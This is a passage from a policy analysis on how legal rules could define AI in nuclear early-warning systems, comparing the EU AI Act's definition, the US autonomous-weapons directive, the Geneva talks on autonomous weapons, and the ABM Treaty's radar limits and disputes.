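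Under paragraph 4, the First Committee will return to the subject in the autumn of 2026. A sponsor wanting to answer Russia and India on the substance could start by defining human control instead of AI. Paragraph 1 does not depend on what AI means, but nobody can apply it to a warning system without knowing whether a crew must approve each alert or only needs to be able to see and reject it.

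## How the EU AI Act separates AI from ordinary software

The European Union's AI Act does not regulate missile warning, because Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. One reason for the exclusion, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is that defence policy is subject to public international law. France is the only nuclear-armed state in the EU. The Act is relevant to nuclear rules only because its drafters faced the same problem of separating AI from ordinary software. They had to do so in binding law, which neither the nuclear pledges nor resolution 80/23 attempted.

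### The seven elements

Article 3(1), as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, describes an AI system as "machine-based" and able to work with "varying levels of autonomy". The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and has explicit or implicit objectives. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

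This division into seven comes from the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in February and formally adopted in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Six of the seven elements exclude almost no warning software. Every warning computer is a machine whose objective is to find missiles. It produces predictions, such as a point of impact, that change what officers see on a display. This should count as influencing a virtual environment.

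The autonomy requirement is nearly as easy to meet. The European Commission interprets it as some independence from human involvement, which excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to type in the data but produces the answer by itself qualifies. The computer at Clear in 1961 would have met the requirement, even though people relayed its warnings.

The Act says that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may learn by itself and change its behaviour while in use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. If the Act required it, a developer could take a neural network outside the definition by freezing its parameters. The European Commission adds that an adapted system may give a different result for the same input. A radar threshold that rises with background noise does not adapt in this sense, because the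 same readings always produce the same threshold.

The remaining criterion is "infers", which the European Commission calls an indispensable condition. The Commission takes it to mean that an AI system must infer *how* to generate outputs. This happens mainly while developers build the system, when a technique derives a model or an algorithm from data or encoded knowledge. A Kalman filter infers a missile's speed from its positions in the ordinary sense of the word, but on the Commission's reading it does not infer how to track the missile, because people had already written the equations. The Act's explanatory text mentions both senses, however, and if the ordinary one were enough, almost any program that calculates something would be AI.

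The Act's definition closely follows one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. OECD members approved the current version in November 2023 (OECD, 2024). The OECD puts autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, where it states that AI systems vary in both. OECD staff explained that the older phrase, "operate with varying levels", could suggest that a single system's autonomy changes over time, but the EU kept that phrase for autonomy. The wording might be familiar to the four nuclear-armed states that belong to the OECD (France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States), but the other five (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) had no vote on it.

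### When hand-written rules count as AI

The European Commission's *Recital 12*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, comes closest to separating legacy automation from machine learning. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which seems to describe rule-based processing. But it also lists two kinds of technique that enable a system to infer, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which people encode the knowledge.

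The second family includes expert systems, which store rules written by specialists and use a reasoning engine to combine them. The European Commission gives early programs for medical diagnosis as a prominent example. These programs count as AI even though they learned nothing from data.

A hypothetical example from missile warning shows how small the difference can be. Engineers give a reasoning engine three rules: a hot spot that lasts ten seconds is either a fire or a rocket motor, a hot spot that moves is not a fire, and a rocket motor above a missile field belongs to a missile. The engine combines these rules to infer that a moving hot spot that lasts ten seconds above a missile field is a missile. The engineers could instead write one instruction that reports a missile whenever a hot spot meets those conditions. The two programs always give the same answer, and people wrote every rule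 in both. Yet the first is an expert system, while the second is a predefined instruction that Recital 12 appears to exclude.

The distinction makes more sense for large systems. An engine with several thousand rules can combine them in ways none of their authors foresaw, so its answers may be as hard for users to predict as a learned model's. Neither the recital nor the guidelines specify how many rules that takes.

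The European Commission also gives examples that are hard to reconcile. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI, but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and countermoves. It names medical expert systems as AI, then mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

### The excluded groups

The guidelines describe four groups of software that may fall outside the definition, even though some of it can infer "in a narrow manner". The European Commission's general reason is that these systems have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. This reason is odd because the definition doesn't require an AI system to be able to adjust in service.

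| Excluded group | Example in the guidelines | Reason for exclusion | Can it contain machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation | Learned approximations that speed up a weather simulation | It improves an established method without going beyond basic data processing | Yes |
| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's customers | It follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage | No |
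| Classical heuristics | A chess program that scores positions by preset rules | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data | No |
| Simple prediction | Last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast | A basic statistical rule can match its performance | Yes |

Two of the groups can therefore contain machine learning. In the weather example, learned models approximate processes such as turbulence inside a physics-based simulation. Another European Commission example is a communications satellite that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. The Commission excludes such systems because their adjustments improve computing performance without changing how they make decisions. A developer who wanted to avoid the Act would have an incentive to describe a learned component as a way of speeding up an older method.

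According to the European Commission, use "in consolidated manner for many years" can indicate that a system does not go beyond basic data processing, and is therefore outside the Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission says this only about mathematical optimisation, and does not make long use decisive. The reasoning would still appeal to a state with old radars, because it treats a method's age as evidence of what kind of method it is.

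A method's age is poor evidence of whether it counts as AI. The perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples, dates from 1958, two years before Kalman published his filter. Expert systems, which the Commission counts as AI, go back to the 1960s and 1970s. Long use can give engineers time to find a method's faults, which is a good reason to trust it more, but it doesn't show whether the method learns. Thule's radar processing involved no learning even when it was new in 1960, and a learned filter that enters service today will be well established by 2050.

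The exclusion for simple prediction depends on performance instead. The European Commission excludes all systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically rely on machine learning. Read literally, this would exclude a large neural network whose decision rule nobody could read, if it did no better than a simple formula. To apply the exclusion to a filter for missile tracks, an inspector would need to compare its performance with that of a simpler filter.

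### Four warning components

The guidelines contain no example from missile warning, so the following answers are the author's own interpretation and have no official standing.

A radar threshold that adjusts to noise is almost certainly ordinary software, because following a short formula that people chose is basic data processing. If engineers had fitted the formula's multiplying factor to recorded data, the threshold would probably still be ordinary software, because it would be simple enough to count as simple prediction.

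A Kalman filter is probably outside the Act's definition of AI too, though less clearly. People wrote its equations, and engineers have used it for decades. But it makes predictions and contains a model of how missiles move, and under Recital 12 AI goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The best answer to this objection is that people did the modelling before the filter ran.

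Engineers could also use machine learning to estimate the filter's error sizes from recorded tracks. The EU might still treat the tracker as ordinary software, because the European Commission excludes from the definition of AI systems in which machine learning estimates parameters for an established physics model. A treaty that defined AI by training would cover the tracker.

The hand-written launch classifier is harder to place. Recital 12 excludes it if it is a plain series of checks and people set every threshold. Oko's software may have worked this way, but its engineers may also have taken some thresholds from recorded launches, in which case the rules would not have been defined "solely" by people. If a reasoning engine ran the same checks, the classifier could count as AI even if none of its rules came from data.

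It is uncertain for another reason whether the American signature matching of 1980 counts as AI under the Act. The European Commission lists "matching" among the operations that knowledge-based AI uses to draw conclusions. But it also lists "sorting", and elsewhere treats sorting a database as basic data processing, so the name of an operation does not determine whether a system is AI.

A neural network trained to tell real tracks from false ones is AI on any natural reading of the Act. It closely resembles one of the European Commission's main examples, a spam filter that learns from e-mails people have labelled. It remains AI even if engineers freeze it or an operator can overrule every result. The network changes which tracks count as real, so it affects the decision and not just the speed of the calculation. That distinguishes it from the satellite that shares out bandwidth, which a contractor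 might cite to argue that the network only makes existing processing more efficient.

It is much less certain whether the Act's definition of AI covers a trained classifier as small as the two-weight formula for separating missiles from other objects. Its weights came from data, but it is about as simple as linear or logistic regression, which are long-established ways of fitting weights to examples. The guidelines list both methods under mathematical optimisation, the category that has caused the most argument.

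### Criticism and later changes

In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that the guidelines exclude regression only when it serves mathematical optimisation, and that the Act covers the same methods in any other context. On that view, the two-weight classifier is AI because it sorts objects and does not speed up another calculation. A reader could reach the opposite conclusion by relying on long use or on the exclusion for simple prediction.

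Lenders have the same problem, since many use logistic regression to score borrowers. Industry representatives told the Commission during its consultation that they doubted such models were AI. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) found that practitioners and regulators were still uncertain after the guidelines appeared. More technical information would not resolve the dispute, because everyone involved understands the method and anyone can inspect its code.

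Lawyers criticised the guidelines more broadly. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) argues that the examples have no obvious logic behind them and that the Commission magnified the recital's contradiction about rules written by people. Before the guidelines came out, the European Law Institute had proposed a "Three-Factor Approach" in its response to the consultation, *Guidelines on the Application of the Definition of an AI System* (Wendehorst and Nessler, 2024). The Commission kept to the seven elements instead.

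The law firm Linklaters doubts that the grey area matters much in practice. Its *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* points out that the Act's main duties apply to a few narrow categories, where the technology will often clearly be AI. The European Commission likewise expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. This is a good defence of a vague definition in the EU, where a second test, based on what the system is for, decides which duties apply. It would not work for a ban on AI in early warning. Every warning system has the purpose the ban covers, so the definition alone would decide which software was legal.

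The European Commission has changed little in the guidelines to answer the criticism. The exclusions it adopted in July 2025 match those in its February draft. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* reported that the guidelines would change with experience, but no revised version appears to have followed by October 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes new drafts, but these concern high-risk systems and transparency.

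EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a list of AI types for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. One entry covers symbolic AI, expert systems, and search and optimisation, and another covers machine learning on signal and audio data. The list makes it binding law that some hand-written systems count as AI. It does not show which ones, because it covers only systems that already meet that definition.

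The same amendment changed the Act's grandfathering clause, which exempts existing systems from new duties. The clause is separate from the definition, so a system can be AI and still be exempt. The guidelines give a cut-off of 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved this to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems, depending on the category. Later copies of an exempt model are also exempt if the design stays the same, but a significant design change ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

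A similar clause for early warning would avoid arguments about whether a 1960s tracker is AI. But states keep warning systems for decades and replace their software in stages, so negotiators would have to decide whether adding one learned filter was a significant change to the whole system.

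## How rules on autonomous weapons treat older automated defences

For decades, navies have used guns that select and fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each target. The best known is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds, which leaves almost no time for a sailor to approve a shot. The crew can therefore switch Phalanx to automatic mode, in which its computer fires at objects that meet preset conditions, such as high speed and a heading towards the ship.

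Negotiators writing a rule on autonomous weapons have to decide whether to cover guns like this, exempt them or permit them on conditions, and they would face the same choice about a 1960s missile tracker. The main American policy on autonomous weapons and the UN talks in Geneva both focus on what the weapon does, while the EU's AI Act focuses on how software arrives at its outputs.

### The American directive

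The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a revision of a 2012 directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon meets this definition even if an operator can override it. The definition does not mention AI, and the directive puts its extra requirements for AI in separate clauses. Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, whether people wrote its software or a training procedure produced it.

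The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". The directive's main control is a review by senior officials, three of whom must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and three before it enters service. Among other things, they check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

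Phalanx needs no such approval, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders can easily handle. Four conditions limit the exemption:

- An operator must be able to step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
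- The targets must be equipment and not people.
- The defence must be local, and the attack must either leave little time or come in large numbers.
- The weapon must protect an installation with people in it or a craft with people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense limited the 2012 exemption to "manned" installations and platforms. In 2023 it added a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against equipment. The new exemption does not require a local defence or a time-critical or saturation attack. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The 2023 text also allows networked defence, in which the weapon can be some distance from the installation it protects.

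An exempt weapon is excused only from the senior review. It must still go through testing and legal review, its operators need training, and officials should document why it qualifies for the exemption. The Pentagon thus counts Phalanx as autonomous and permits it under these conditions.

The conditions don't make such weapons safe. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The battery was defending itself against what looked like equipment. The software was presumably hand-written, and it failed at classification, a step that missile warning also involves.

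### When an upgrade counts as new

The exemption has no cut-off date. Phalanx qualifies because of how the Navy uses it, and a gun designed next year around a neural network could qualify in the same way. A grandfather clause would exempt the old gun but require a review of the new one. The timing of the reviews does give old weapons some protection, because both reviews take place before a weapon enters service. Phalanx had been in service for 32 years when the Pentagon issued the directive.

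The rules for an upgraded weapon depend on whether it has already been through senior review. A weapon that passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, so that the approval no longer covers it. A modified weapon that was never reviewed needs a review if it is autonomous, unless its intended use fits an exemption.

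If the Navy replaced the hand-written target selection in Phalanx with a learned model, the gun would still be defending a crewed ship against missiles, so even this change to its central function would not require a senior review. The Navy would need a senior review if it kept the old software but intended the gun to fire at people in small boats. If a weapon outside the exemptions had already passed review, switching it to a learned model might count as a substantial change.

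Engineers must also test changes to software already in service to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. This requirement covers both hand-written and learned software, including software in weapons exempt from senior review. For an old weapon with a new learned component, this testing is probably a more important safeguard than the review.

The Pentagon has published no threshold for "substantially", and there is little past practice to show how it applies the word. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. It also criticises a clause that allows a waiver in cases of "urgent military need".

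A newer Pentagon memorandum bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under this risk-based test, a learned model could require a new review even if the weapon's use stayed the same, but only if someone judged that the model created a new risk.

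The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) 90 days to update it. It also ordered annual reviews to keep up with AI's capabilities. The deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

### The Geneva definition

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024, its expert group on autonomous weapons worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as delegations argued over it.

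The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" while it carries out those tasks. A weapon can still meet this description if an operator set the parameters of its targets, so Phalanx is not excluded just because people choose in advance what kind of object it will attack.

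The word "lethal" could also have exempted Phalanx, which is meant to destroy missiles, not to kill people. The chair had proposed defining "lethal" as able to cause a person's death, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society newsletter on the talks. The December text dropped that definition but still states that a weapon is not excluded just because it can be used only to damage objects.

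The meaning of "identify" is less clear. Phalanx identifies its targets if the word means picking out one object as a target, but a gun that reacts only to speed and heading may not if it means recognising what the object is. The American directive avoids most of this ambiguity by treating identification as part of selecting a target. The December text also allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" without naming any, so states could still exempt close-in defences later.

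The group revised the draft again and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said earlier that day that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its design purpose or primary function. Some delegations had proposed wording based on purpose or function, but the group had not adopted it.

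A government could argue that an older defence such as Phalanx isn't an autonomous weapon because its primary function is to protect a ship. A test based on capability rules out that argument, and would cover the gun even if its crew always kept it in manual mode.

In den Bosch also explained that human selection takes a weapon outside the definition only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as one formation they have identified. If they choose only a class of target and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the weapon still falls within it. Phalanx crews choose only a class, since they cannot know in advance which missiles will come.

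### Broad definitions, narrow definitions and the Review Conference

Rules can define autonomous weapons broadly without banning all of them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position. Under either proposal, a ship's gun that fires only at missiles would probably be legal but subject to limits.

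The December text has the same structure. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For other weapons, it recommends measures such as limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements. Phalanx could meet most of these without much change, because it has a short range, fires at military objects and has an off switch. One measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would affect a model that kept learning in service but not one that was frozen.

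States would also review any modification to an existing weapon that had "a significant impact" on how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its likely effects. Adding a learned model that changed which objects Phalanx attacked would presumably require such a review, although the American directive would not require senior review of the same upgrade.

China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 position paper. An autonomous weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Phalanx does not meet several of these criteria. A ban based on such a definition is easy to accept because it covers nothing that armed forces already own, but it might never apply to any weapon, since few commanders would want one they could not stop.

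The main objection to a broad definition is that it would bring useful defences under rules not yet written. Türkiye joined the consensus in September but stated for the record that the definition is only descriptive and the text creates no new legal obligations. It also said that one of the recommended measures does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised, "including for self-protection". Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, so the December measures may differ from those in the final report.

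The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Before the final compromise, EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that the United States favoured a non-binding instrument and that Russia called restrictions premature. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* adds Israel to the opponents of a binding agreement.

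Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference president told reporters the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The legal status of close-in defences is therefore still open, even though the agreed definition appears to include them.

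### What applies to early warning

Neither set of rules applies to a system that only gives warning. The American directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The Geneva text is based on the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm. A warning radar does not attack anyone, so those requirements provide no standard for judging its software.

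The separation is less clear when a sensor also guides a weapon. The December text counts "technological components" as part of an autonomous weapon, and American early-warning radars supply tracking data to missile-defence interceptors. If the interceptors could fire without an operator, the same tracking code might be part of an autonomous weapon when used to guide them but not when used to warn the President.

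Rules for early warning could still borrow the method of defining a system by what it does without a person. In early warning, the nearest equivalent to engaging a target is sending an alarm to leaders or nuclear forces. A rule could cover any system that, once switched on, can send such an alarm without an operator's approval. It would have covered Oko in 1983 if Podvig is right that the system's computer forwarded the alarm automatically. The rule would treat hand-written and learned software alike, but it would miss software that filters out a real missile, because that software sends no alarm.

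The Geneva test for upgrades would cover that filter. Northrop's software changes which tracks count as real, so adding it to an old ground system would require a review under an equivalent rule, while replacing a worn-out display would not. The test would have worked less well at NORAD in 1980, because the faulty chip was in a machine that sent messages to other command posts and would not have been described as identifying missiles.

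The conditions for exempting Phalanx are harder to apply to nuclear early warning. A mistake by the gun does most of its damage near the ship, but a false nuclear warning could lead to retaliation against another country. Short warning time is also the main reason to let Phalanx fire automatically, but it makes automation more dangerous in nuclear warning because leaders have less time to discover an error.

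Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea belongs to the convention, and none of them blocked the broad definition in September, when the rules attached to it were still undecided and might not be binding. This is some evidence that they could accept a broad definition of automated warning on similar terms, but not that they would accept limits on the warning systems they already operate.

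## How the ABM Treaty separated permitted radars from prohibited ones

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on early-warning radars in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Its main aim was to stop either country from building a nationwide defence against the other's missiles. Such a defence needs large radars to find incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them, and early-warning radars already find warheads. The negotiators wanted to limit defence radars but keep warning radars, although similar hardware could serve as either. Their rules did not mention computers or software.

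### Location, size and tests

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) counts a radar as an ABM radar if a country built it "for an ABM role" or has tested that type "in an ABM mode". The role depends on the builder's intent, which another government cannot observe. American negotiators knew how close early warning was to missile defense. In 1970 they had told the Soviet side that its Hen House early-warning radars had "a significant ABM potential", and that they would object to more anti-aircraft missiles around them. The negotiators therefore added rules about things that satellites and other intelligence could detect, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

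One rule, in Article VI(b), barred each country from deploying early-warning radars "in the future" except "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A coastal radar facing the sea can detect approaching missiles but cannot track them once they pass overhead towards targets inland, so it is of limited use for guiding interceptors there. It is also easy to attack, which makes it a poor basis for a national defence. The words "in the future" exempted radars already in place, including the original one at Thule.

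In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty, the two countries also agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a "potential" above three million, with some exceptions. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically instead of turning its antenna, so it can follow many objects at once, as missile defence requires. Its potential is its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. For radars that search the same part of the sky in the same time, the range at which a radar can detect a given object grows with the fourth root of its potential.

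The phased-array radar that the United States later built at Thule shows how low the limit was. The Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense and Early Warning Radars*, a report from 2000, gives each face of the radar a diameter of 25.6 metres and a mean power of 255 kilowatts:

Area = π × 12.8² ≈ 515 square metres

Potential = 255,000 × 515 ≈ 131 million

One face therefore exceeds the limit by a factor of almost 44. To comply while keeping the same antenna, the operators would have had to cut its power to about 5.8 kilowatts, which would have reduced its search range by a factor of about 2.6. A rival can measure the antenna's area from a satellite photograph and, with more difficulty, estimate its power from the signal it transmits.

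An early-warning radar of this size could be legal only under one of the exceptions in the agreed statements, which covered ABM radars at permitted sites, early-warning radars that obeyed the location rule, and radars that tracked objects in space or helped to verify treaties. A space-tracking radar could be any size and stand anywhere. But warheads spend most of their flight in space, and a radar that tracks satellites well can often track them too, so this exception made legality depend on the radar's purpose again.

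Under the last rule, in Article VI(a), each country promised not to give other radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and not to test them in an ABM mode. The treaty did not define such a test, but in 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had set up for disputes, and recorded it in the *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*. A radar counts as tested in an ABM mode if it tracks a strategic missile and guides an interceptor towards it, or if it tracks the missile while working with another radar that does both. These tests involve launches, which the other country can watch. The definition excludes early-warning radars, which track missiles in normal operation, and any test before the treaty was signed.

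### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, about 740 km from the nearest Soviet border. The radar, which violated the treaty, faced north-east across Soviet territory. The building rose ten storeys above the surrounding land, yet construction had gone on for several years before the satellite detected it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

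The Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty's location rule if it was built for early warning. The Soviet government claimed that it was for tracking objects in space and could therefore be built anywhere. American officials replied that it resembled other Soviet early-warning radars, that its antennas were angled to detect missiles coming over the horizon, and that it filled a gap in Soviet warning coverage. Photographs showed the radar's location and orientation but could not establish its purpose, which the two governments disputed for six years.

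Soviet officials privately knew that the Americans were right. Katayev (1986), a note by a defence specialist on the Communist Party's staff, acknowledges that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward, to cover missiles coming from the north-east. The note adds that the Americans had heard many explanations about space tracking and disputed them.

Eleven months later, six senior officials advised the leadership on how to bargain over the radar. Their *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987) suggested extending a halt in construction if the United States stopped similar work in Britain and agreed to talks. As a last resort, they would dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years.

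The United States instructed its delegation to a 1988 review of the treaty to reject any exchange of Krasnoyarsk for the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that after the meeting, Washington warned it might declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

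In September 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister and one of the six officials, told his American counterpart that the station was an early-warning radar after all. Arms Control Wonk (2019) reports that the Soviet Union had put it there for convenience and to save money. A legal site would have meant building one or two radars in the remote north-east, far from the main transport routes. The next month, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation of ABM" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). His government agreed to dismantle it.

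Most of the technical evidence weighs against the fear of some Americans that the radar would direct a nationwide missile defence. Radars of its type operated at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of a modern ABM radar. At that frequency they track less accurately, and nuclear explosions can easily blind them. American congressional visitors in 1987 also found ordinary windows on most floors and no protection against nuclear blast. The location rule had therefore prohibited a radar that probably served the purpose the negotiators wanted to allow. They had accepted the risk of such errors to get a rule that both governments could check.

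### The replacements at Thule and Fylingdales

The United States replaced its old radar at Thule with a phased array between 1983 and 1987, and began similar work at Fylingdales in England in 1988. Both stations were outside American territory, so a new early-warning radar at either site would have broken the location rule. The old radars were exempt because they predated the treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether the exemption also covered their replacements.

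Article VII permits "modernization and replacement", but only of ABM systems and their components, and the treaty does not mention modernising early-warning radars. The United States and Britain took this omission as permission. A British minister told the House of Lords that the treaty restricts only future deployments and that Fylingdales had its radar long before 1972 (Hansard, 1986). On this view, the Americans were improving an existing radar, not deploying a new one. There was also a practical argument for modernisation. Without it, both countries would have had to keep 1960s equipment running or lose a source of warning, and unreliable warning is dangerous for everyone.

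In July 1987 the Soviet government protested that the treaty prohibited a "qualitatively new" tracking system outside American territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos*. The agreed statements support this argument. The size limit applies only to phased arrays, so it covered the new radars but not the old ones. The only exception that fits an early-warning radar requires it to obey the location rule, and neither Greenland nor Yorkshire is on the edge of American territory. The new Fylingdales radar also has three faces and covers every direction, so it could hardly count as "oriented outward".

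An American analyst also argued, in the Christian Science Monitor's *Updating radars violates treaty*, that the treaty bans ABM components abroad and that phased-array radars could be such components. This argument is weaker because both governments accepted that these radars were mainly for early warning.

*U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, compared the American position to the old joke about a grandfather's axe, which is still his axe after two new handles and a new head. It said the Americans had turned the axe into a chainsaw, which the treaty banned. The comparison is fair to the treaty's text, because a government can replace an exempt radar with a similar one and plausibly call it the same radar, but a phased array belongs to a class with its own limits.

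The Soviet Union had the better reading of the treaty's text. In 1980 the US Air Force had told Congress that it had decided against phased arrays at the two stations, partly because they might conflict with the treaty. But the American argument was stronger on the treaty's purpose, since radars in Greenland and England would add little to a defence of the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Shevardnadze used his admission about Krasnoyarsk to demand "a clear answer" about the two stations. The United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit them but kept both radars.

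An exemption for existing early-warning software would lead to the same dispute as soon as engineers added a learned filter. Negotiators could avoid part of that dispute by listing the changes that would end the exemption. The ABM Treaty had no such list for early-warning radars.

### An upgrade inside the computers

By 2000 the United States was planning another upgrade of its early-warning radars, this time to help guide interceptors. According to the Congressional Research Service, engineers would replace the computers, the displays, the communications equipment and the unit that generates and receives the radar signal. They would also rewrite the software to find small objects sooner, track them better and distinguish warheads from other objects.

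The new signal unit would use a wider band of frequencies, which lets a radar distinguish objects that are closer together. The smallest gap it can detect between objects is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth. Widening the band at Thule from 10 to 30 megahertz would reduce that gap from 15 metres to 5. The antenna and the mean power would stay the same, so the radar's potential would still be 131 million.

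Article VI(a) arguably prohibited this upgrade because it would have given early-warning radars a role in countering strategic missiles, though a satellite could not have detected the change. The two governments never had to settle whether it was prohibited, because the United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, which Article XV allowed on six months' notice.

Six months later, Washington asked Britain for permission to upgrade Fylingdales. Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, told Parliament that the work essentially meant changing computer hardware and software, and that it would not change the radar's power and was not expected to change its appearance. He also recalled, in the statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that workers had replaced the station's white "golf ball" domes with a pyramid in the late 1980s. According to Lee, a critic of the project, Parliament's defence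 committee supported the upgrade but called it a "change of use", not simply a replacement of old computers.

The replacement that began in 1988 gave Fylingdales a new building and a new type of antenna, but the radar's main job remained early warning. The later upgrade gave it a new job without changing the building. The treaty's rules on location and size would cover the replacement but not the upgrade, although the upgrade had more to do with missile defence.

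### What could replace location and size

Location, direction and antenna size are observable proxies for a radar's purpose, which outsiders can't see. They worked partly because a large radar takes years to build, so a country that found a violation had time to respond. Engineers can install new software in hours without changing how the building looks. Computing equipment is also a poor proxy, because a small learned model can run on the computers that ran the older program.

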